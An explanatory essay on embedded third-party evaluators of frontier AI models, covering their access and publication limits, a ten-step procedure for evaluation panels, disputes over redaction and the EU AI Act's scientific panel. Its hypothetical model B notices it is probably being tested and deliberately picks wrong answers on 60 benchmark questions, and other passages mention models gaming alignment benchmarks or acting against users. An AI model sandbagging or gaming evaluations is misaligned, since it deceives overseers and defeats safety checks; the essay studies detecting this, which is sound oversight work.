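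OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower and varies with the task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

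The new arrangements also change who controls what the evaluators publish.

| Arrangement | Evidence available | Control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | The model, benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview | Anthropic could review and edit the text |
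| METR inside Anthropic, from October | Internal tools and employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto conclusions |
| Apollo inside OpenAI, four months | Selected models and training data, monitoring records and approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions, and staff statements need confirmation |
| Transluce inside OpenAI, six weeks | A few models, internal alignment tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

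Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic has no veto. But the right to redact can matter almost as much as a veto, as it did for METR's November study of research at Anthropic. METR could at least publish a table showing which important evidence it was and wasn't free to discuss.

More access can change what an assessor concludes about the same model. On 23 September, METR recorded its views on Claude Mythos 5.2, based on access to the model and some information from Anthropic. When METR (2026) published those views in November, it referred readers to a newer study for a broader understanding, because that study drew on much more internal information. A benchmark score for Mythos 5.2 would have been the same in both months, but by November METR knew more about how Anthropic's researchers used such models.

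Conversations with staff are probably the hardest evidence to replace. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). At OpenAI, Apollo's team must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved. None of the evaluators can read the internal messaging system.

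*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that also bar Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from office rumours, but it also filters out the statements OpenAI would be least willing to confirm, which may be the most informative. Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers can at least know that there is a gap.

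Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail and says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce will report which evidence it requested, which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The full version of its findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI gave Transluce only the reassuring transcripts, the list of refusals would be a warning, although evaluators can't request documents they don't know exist.

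### The dispute over independence

A month before METR's team moved in, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff for the job and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges also cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Accounting rules would probably disqualify auditors with ties like these.

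Part of Anthropic's answer is that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so someone has to examine that material in private. The people with the expertise to do this come from a small field, and many of them know each other. METR tested the Mythos models without payment, and Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot.

Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be polite if it needs the company to invite it back. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic, for instance over the company's staff survey, which suggests that it doesn't simply approve whatever the company says. However, it agreed that the risk was low on that occasion, which could reflect either an honest assessment or a wish to stay on good terms. Its criticisms can't settle whether an evaluator with no ties would have reached the same verdict.

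The comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors is weaker than the case for giving evaluators access. Bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't dismiss them. Embedded evaluators can find and describe problems, within the limits of their agreement, but they can't order a company to fix them.

OpenAI's critics worry more about the programme's scope than about friendships. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its own limits as essential. Apollo has already used that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During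 AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to tell whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

An independent and thorough evaluation can still have no effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 179 findings that met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of a wider group of 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

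The 86% may overstate how often companies ignore evaluators, since a company can fix a problem without announcing it or crediting the people who found it. Nobody can tell from public documents whether the company quietly fixed it or left it alone. Evaluators inside the company could tell, if their agreement lets them investigate and report what they find.

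## How to structure a frontier evaluation panel

Better access gives evaluators more to read, but they still need a way to turn it into a verdict. Research on other panels supports a ten-step procedure, although the support varies widely by step.

| Step | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Fix the question and the decision rule | Borrowed from clinical guidelines |
| 2. State what each score measures, its error and its inference gap | Borrowed from clinical guidelines |
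| 3. Record private judgments of the transcripts before showing the headline score | Only argued for |
| 4. Judge each dimension separately | Borrowed from hiring |
| 5. Exchange figures together with reasons | Tested on panels |
| 6. Revise privately | Tested on panels |
| 7. Combine the estimates by a rule chosen beforehand | Tested on panels |
| 8. Record dissent | Only argued for |
| 9. Give written reasons for any departure from a threshold | Borrowed from NICE |
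| 10. Compare verdicts with outcomes | Borrowed from forecasting |

"Tested on panels" means researchers have tried the step on groups in other fields. Nobody seems to have tested all ten steps together in any field, so the order and the details are partly guesswork.

### The question, the rule and the score sheet

The organiser could ask the panel a question that a trial could settle, even if nobody has time to run one before the release. For example, panellists could estimate the probability that, in an eight-week trial, at least twice as many novices would finish a harmless practice task with the model as with the internet alone. "Could this model help an untrained person do harmful laboratory work?" is too vague for seven people to interpret the same way.

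The members also need to know what will follow from their answer. Suppose the developer keeps its 80% threshold but treats it as a default:

- A model that scores 80% or more gets extra safeguards, unless the panel's final median is below 10% and the members can name a fact that the score misses and that others can check.
- A model that scores less gets no extra safeguards, unless the final median is 25% or more and the members can name such a fact.

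If the median is between 10% and 25%, the default stands. These two figures depend on how much risk is acceptable and how burdensome the safeguards are, so the scientists on the panel have no special authority to choose them. Whoever is accountable for the release should set them before anyone knows the score, because afterwards everyone can see which figures would produce the verdict they want.

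The rule should also cover measurement error. If the developer compares the threshold with the top of the score's 95% interval instead of the score itself, a score just over 76% on the 500 questions is enough to trigger safeguards.

A developer that knows the threshold can aim to score just below it. Keeping some questions secret makes this harder. A threshold that made sense last year may also be useless once every model passes it. An expiry date helps with this, but it gives the developer a regular opportunity to loosen the rule. The developer should therefore change the threshold only between cases and explain the change in writing.

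For step 2, the organiser writes a short sheet on each score. For the 82%, the organiser would give the interval, note that the questions involve no laboratory work, and state whether the answers might have been in the training data. The most useful item would be how earlier models with similar scores did in trials.

Suppose 20 earlier models have been through trials, and ten of them helped novices. Eight of those ten had scored 80% or more, and so had one of the ten that didn't help. A score in that range is then eight times as likely from a model that helps as from one that doesn't (0.8/0.1). By Bayes' rule, an assessor who thought a new model had a 10% chance of helping after reading the transcripts should raise that to 47% if it scores in that range. If three of the unhelpful models had scored that high instead of one, the assessor should raise it only to 23%. Real panels will rarely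 have more than two or three such trials, so the sheet should show how much the answer depends on a few cases.

### Transcripts before the headline score

Each assessor then reads the transcripts and writes down a probability before seeing the 82% score. This order is meant to limit anchoring, but the weak evidence for selective recall suggests that hiding the score may help less than it appears to.

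One objection to hiding a score at first is that it is valid information, and assessors may give it too little weight when they see it later. In experiments, people typically move only about three-tenths of the way towards advice. At that rate, an assessor who starts at 10% and should reach 47% would stop at 21%. Putting the calculation on the score sheet might help, because assessors would see how far the score should move them and would have to find a reason for moving less.

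A handful of transcripts can also give a worse first impression of a model than a score would, because testers tend to save the most alarming or funniest conversations, while a benchmark score covers every question. The organiser should add a random sample of conversations and label each conversation as random or selected.

If the developer has already announced the score, the organiser can't hide it. The organiser can then ask outside specialists who haven't followed the release to grade the transcripts, or accept that this step won't work.

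### The mediating assessments protocol

Step 4 comes from the mediating assessments protocol, which Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony proposed for companies in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). They compare a board considering an acquisition to an interviewer considering a job candidate. Both quickly form an overall impression that is simpler and more consistent than the facts. That impression changes slowly as new facts come in, and it can depend on things that shouldn't count, as when an interviewer sees leadership in a tall man with a deep voice.

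The protocol makes people wait before they form an overall view. Kahneman said that one of its essential purposes was "basically to delay intuition", the NZ Herald reports. It has three core elements:

1. The decision makers choose a handful of key attributes in advance. Ratings of these attributes are the "mediating assessments".
2. People rate each attribute from the facts, without letting the ratings, or each other, influence them.
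3. They discuss the overall decision only when all the ratings are complete, unless they find a deal-breaker such as accounting fraud.

In an acquisition, the team that investigates the target company ends each chapter of its report by rating how strongly the evidence in that chapter supports or counts against the deal, "leaving aside how important this topic is to the overall decision". Board members take the chapters in order and decide, first individually and then as a group, whether to accept each rating. They save general comments until all the ratings are on display, then discuss the deal as a whole and vote.

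Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against fixed weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because a weighted sum can miss how the attributes interact. They suggest evaluating make-or-break attributes first. For example, the cost of a new technology hardly matters if the technology doesn't work.

In *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a passage from their book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend relative ratings for recurring decisions. A venture capital firm that adopted the protocol keeps a list of founders it has met and asks which of them a new founder most resembles in technical skill, for example. The firm had found that a word like "strong" could mean different things depending on the impression people had already formed. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein add that each assessment should take an outside view where possible, which means starting from how similar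 cases turned out.

The best evidence comes from hiring. In 1956, Kahneman replaced the Israeli Army's overall ratings of recruits with separate scores for six traits, including punctuality and sense of duty. A simple average of the six predicted performance better than an intuitive judgment after an unstructured interview. Combining that average with an intuitive judgment made after scoring the traits gave the best predictions. Dozens of later studies also found that structured interviews lead to more accurate decisions.

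There is much less evidence for the protocol itself. Members of the venture capital firm said that it saved time and had led to better decisions on several investments, but Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony wrote that its quantitative effects "will take years to assess". An army can follow thousands of recruits, whereas a board considers one acquisition at a time and may never learn how the rejected ones would have turned out.

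The army result shows that a late intuitive judgment deserves some weight alongside the average, but the protocol lets that judgment decide the matter. Two boards with identical ratings could therefore reach opposite verdicts because they weighted the ratings differently. Ricky Morton, who advises on large British government contracts, says in a comment on the article that procurement rules there require explicit weights. Executives complain that this reduces their expertise to a formula, but Morton has found that the approach works.

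The invented panel could rate four things: whether the model's instructions are correct, whether it notices a user's mistakes, whether it can adapt to the equipment a novice has, and how much it adds to what a search engine would find. Correctness is the critical item. The biologists are best placed to rate it, but at least two people should rate every item. Each rater should finish one item for all the transcripts before starting the next. Otherwise, a model that writes fluently may get credit for catching mistakes it missed.

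Relative ratings suit AI because assessors may find it easier to judge whether a model troubleshoots better than last year's model did than to rate it 70 out of 100. But if every new model is more capable than the last, one that ranks in the middle of this year's group could be more dangerous than any model from two years ago. The panel should therefore compare new models with a fixed set of old ones, preferably ones that have been through trials.

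### Exchanging reasons and combining estimates

The assessors then see the score sheet, the ratings and each other's estimates, with a short reason for every estimate. In the Delphi experiments, people who saw reasons improved more than people who saw only averages. The organiser should leave out names but show the engineers' and the biologists' estimates separately, since a pooled median can hide a disagreement between the two groups.

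After a discussion, panellists revise their estimates privately, as in the IDEA protocol. The organiser then takes the median, as the rule specified. A panel could reasonably use the mean instead, which gives an alarmed minority more influence, as long as it decides this before panellists submit their estimates.

Anyone whose view differs much from the median should write a paragraph explaining why and what evidence would change their mind. No experiment shows that this improves verdicts, but it takes little effort and gives the next panel something to check. It also avoids the problem with Anthropic's staff survey, where two people with very different estimates could both choose the lowest option.

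### Two models, two verdicts

Suppose the panel uses this procedure for two models. Model A is the one that scored 82%, and model B scored 71%.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score (95% interval) | 82% (79–85%) | 71% (67–75%) |
| Default | Extra safeguards | No extra safeguards |
| First estimates, from transcripts | 5, 5, 8, 10, 12, 20, 40% | 20, 25, 30, 35, 45, 60, 75% |
| First median | 10% | 35% |
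| Final estimates | 8, 20, 25, 30, 35, 45, 60% | 25, 35, 40, 45, 50, 65, 80% |
| Final median | 30% | 45% |
| Verdict | Default stands | Panel overrides the default |

The score should prevail for model A. Several members want to waive the safeguards because, in the transcripts, the model gives clumsy advice and testers often have to repeat themselves. But the testers spent only an afternoon with the model, and records of earlier trials show that models that later helped novices had looked just as clumsy in short tests. The members' impression is accurate, but it is weak evidence of what happens over eight weeks. After reading the score sheet, most members raise their estimates. The median is now 30%, within the range of 23% to 47% calculated for someone starting at 10%. The assessor who stays at 8% writes a dissent predicting that novices will give up on the model within a week, which a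 trial could test.

For model B, the transcripts should override the score, because in one the model gives a complete procedure for the practice task, and two outside specialists confirm every step. One success might be a fluke, so the engineers run the same request 20 times. The model gets it right 14 times (70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%).

An engineer also reads the model's reasoning on the benchmark. On 60 of the 145 questions the model got wrong, it worked out the right answer, noted that it was probably in a test, and chose another option. Counting those 60 as correct raises the score from 355 out of 500 (71%) to 415 (83%). Someone outside the panel repeats the count and gets the same result. The panel now has two facts that the 71% score didn't reflect, and the median is well above 25%, so the panel requires the safeguards.

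The override uses numbers as much as the original score did. The transcripts provided a reason to run the request again and examine how the model had reached its wrong answers.

### Rules for overriding a score

People who want a particular verdict can usually find a written reason for it, so requiring written reasons may just produce better excuses. NICE's committees have to explain their departures too, but readers can't tell from an explanation alone whether it came before or after the conclusion. Some further rules would make excuses harder:

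- The panel lists the main kinds of acceptable reason in advance, such as leaked answers, deliberate underperformance or a specialist-checked procedure.
- Someone with no stake in the release checks the fact.
- The panel looks equally hard for facts that would raise the estimate and facts that would lower it.
- The organiser keeps a public count of overrides in each direction.

A list of reasons made in advance will miss some surprises. The panel can accept a reason that isn't on the list, but should then ask for a second check and decide whether to add it for later cases.

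The count can reveal a pattern that no single explanation would. If a panel were equally likely to err in either direction, the chance that at least nine of ten overrides would favour release would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. Such a result could mean that the members are giving in to the developer or that the threshold is too strict. If the threshold is too strict, the developer should change it openly instead of relying on the panel to waive it.

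Panels are slow compared with release schedules. METR's ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 would probably be enough for one round if the organiser had finished the first two steps beforehand, but a trial with novices takes months. The simplest answer is to apply temporary safeguards to any new model until the panel finishes, perhaps with access limited to a small group of users. This would restrict harmless models too, but it would give the developer a reason to hand over evidence early. Small updates could go through a shorter review. These measures don't address harm that a model might do inside the company before its release, so the panel would have to start while the developer is still testing.

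### Checking the verdicts later

When a trial eventually answers the question, the organiser can score the estimates. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. If model A turns out to double the novices' success rate, the panel's first median of 10% scores 0.81 and its final median of 30% scores 0.49. Both are worse than the 0.25 from always guessing 50%, but one case is almost no evidence of a panel's skill.

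Over many cases, the organiser can compare the average scores of the first and final medians to see whether steps 5 and 6 are worth the time. If the final medians are no more accurate, the discussion isn't helping. For cases in which the panel overrode a threshold, the organiser can also check whether the panel's judgment was more accurate than the threshold's prediction. In hiring, managers who more often overruled a job test got worse results, and an AI panel should find out whether its overrides also make its results worse.

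This works only for questions that a trial can answer, which excludes real misuse.

### Publishing the evidence or only the verdict

A panel could follow every step and still publish only a one-sentence conclusion. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), an essay written in a personal capacity, Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can.

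Cotra points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to do well on them. Most of the companies' safety claims are too vague to prove right or wrong. Cotra therefore thinks outside evaluators should spend less effort verifying claims and more producing evidence, as scientists do when they form hypotheses and look for ways to test them.

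According to Cotra, publication has three benefits. Competitors find it hard, socially and legally, to share details in private, so public reports are the main way they learn about each other's safety work. Outside scientists could help set standards, and because they gain less from rapid progress, they might balance safety and speed differently. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

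Secrecy can affect a panel's verdict as well as its readers. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (July 2026), Cotra writes that while METR was preparing its first Frontier Risk Report, only a tiny group within METR could see and discuss all the information from the companies for months. Once the redactions were complete and the group could talk to more people, "a whole host of new considerations and framings naturally cropped up". Confidentiality can therefore remove much of the value of step 5.

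Redaction notices are only a partial remedy. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluators explain that they had to judge which deletions were relevant to their conclusions, and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a specific note. They sent the companies a draft a week before publication to inform them, not to seek their approval. They also acknowledge that their need for good working relationships influenced the process, which gave the companies a "silent exit option."

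Developers have a serious argument for redaction, because some of the evidence could help criminals or competitors. Anthropic's examples are details of computing power and training. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee on 4 December, published as *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company declined to share the unredacted version of METR's November study. It called the loss of outside checking "a trade-off" that it continues to assess.

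Both sides are partly right because they are mostly talking about different evidence. Everyone is safer when companies copy each other's monitoring methods, which is Cotra's first benefit, but copying ways of automating research speeds up the process that worries both Anthropic and Cotra. However, a company can call almost any embarrassing fact commercially sensitive, and outsiders can't check that claim without seeing the fact.

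The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. In his letter, also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), he accepted that there was a case for withholding commercial secrets from the public but asked for the full report in confidence by 11 December. Confidential disclosure would meet most of Anthropic's stated objection, since the committee doesn't train models, though every additional reader makes a leak more likely. The public would get less than Cotra wants and would still have to trust others' judgment, but they could rely on the committee's as well as the evaluator's and the company's.

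Some secrecy is unavoidable when assessing biological risk. If model B's transcript concerned real harmful work, the panel couldn't publish the procedure that justified its override. It could still publish the question and the rule, all seven first and final estimates, the reasons and dissents, the marking criteria, and the result of 14 successes in 20 attempts. A second group of specialists with permission to see the transcript could check the marking. Publishing individual estimates might make some members more cautious, so the panel should probably leave out their names.

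### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

In September 2026, more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The open letter sets out five conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies:

- The evaluators are independent, have full editorial control, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
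- Companies use several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.
- The evaluators can publish their methods, findings and evidence and speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding continues even when the conclusions are unwelcome.
- The evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

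These conditions mostly concern what a panel needs from a company, while the ten steps concern how its members reach a verdict. A panel could meet all five conditions and still show everyone the headline score first, let the most senior member speak first and decide by consensus. A careful procedure also helps little if the company chooses which transcripts the members see. The conditions and the steps overlap most on dissent, which the Forum wants evaluators to be free to publish.

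The Forum would allow redaction only through a time-limited process that protects critical interests, which include intellectual property as well as security and privacy. That list is broad enough that Anthropic could argue its deletions from METR's November study qualify. The condition would limit redaction more if someone other than the company decided which interests were critical.

Anthropic is working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. If each examines a different risk, the company gets more expertise but no second opinion on any one question. Having two teams judge the same evidence separately would show how much a verdict depends on who gives it, which the grant panels suggest could be a lot.

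### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act similarly combines numbers and judgment. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this class if technical tools and methods show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

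The default depends on one number. As the accounting firm EY (2025) explains, the law presumes high-impact capabilities when developers use more than 10²⁵ basic calculations to train a model. A common rule of thumb is

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the line. With 8 trillion tokens, it needs 0.96 × 10²⁵ and is below it, although the two models would probably be about equally capable. The figure is easy to calculate before anyone has tested the model, but the inference gap between computing power and danger is even wider than for a benchmark score.

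The law allows exceptions in both directions. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, but according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must reject arguments that aren't substantiated, so the burden of proof is on the developer. For a model below the threshold, the Commission considers the criteria in *Annex XIII* (2024), which include the number of parameters, the computing power used in training, the model's types of input and output, and the "quality or size" of its training data. Size can be counted, but someone has to judge quality, and the annex gives no rule for weighing the criteria against each other.

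Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must be "duly reasoned", and the Commission then decides whether to investigate. Experts in step 9 also give written reasons when they depart from a number, but under Article 90 a different body makes the decision. This keeps the experts' estimate of the risk separate from the choice of how much risk to accept.

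The arrangement is too new to have a track record. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel held only its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it. The Commission has been able to demand access to frontier models since 2 August, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before then (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit of that size can't run a long trial on every new model, so it will probably have to rely heavily on developers' own results.

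The panel could adopt several of the ten steps without a change in the law. Its members could write down private estimates before they discuss a model, and attach the spread of those estimates and any dissents to an alert. The Commission would then know whether an alert reflected broad concern or the strong view of a few members, and could ask those few what they had seen.
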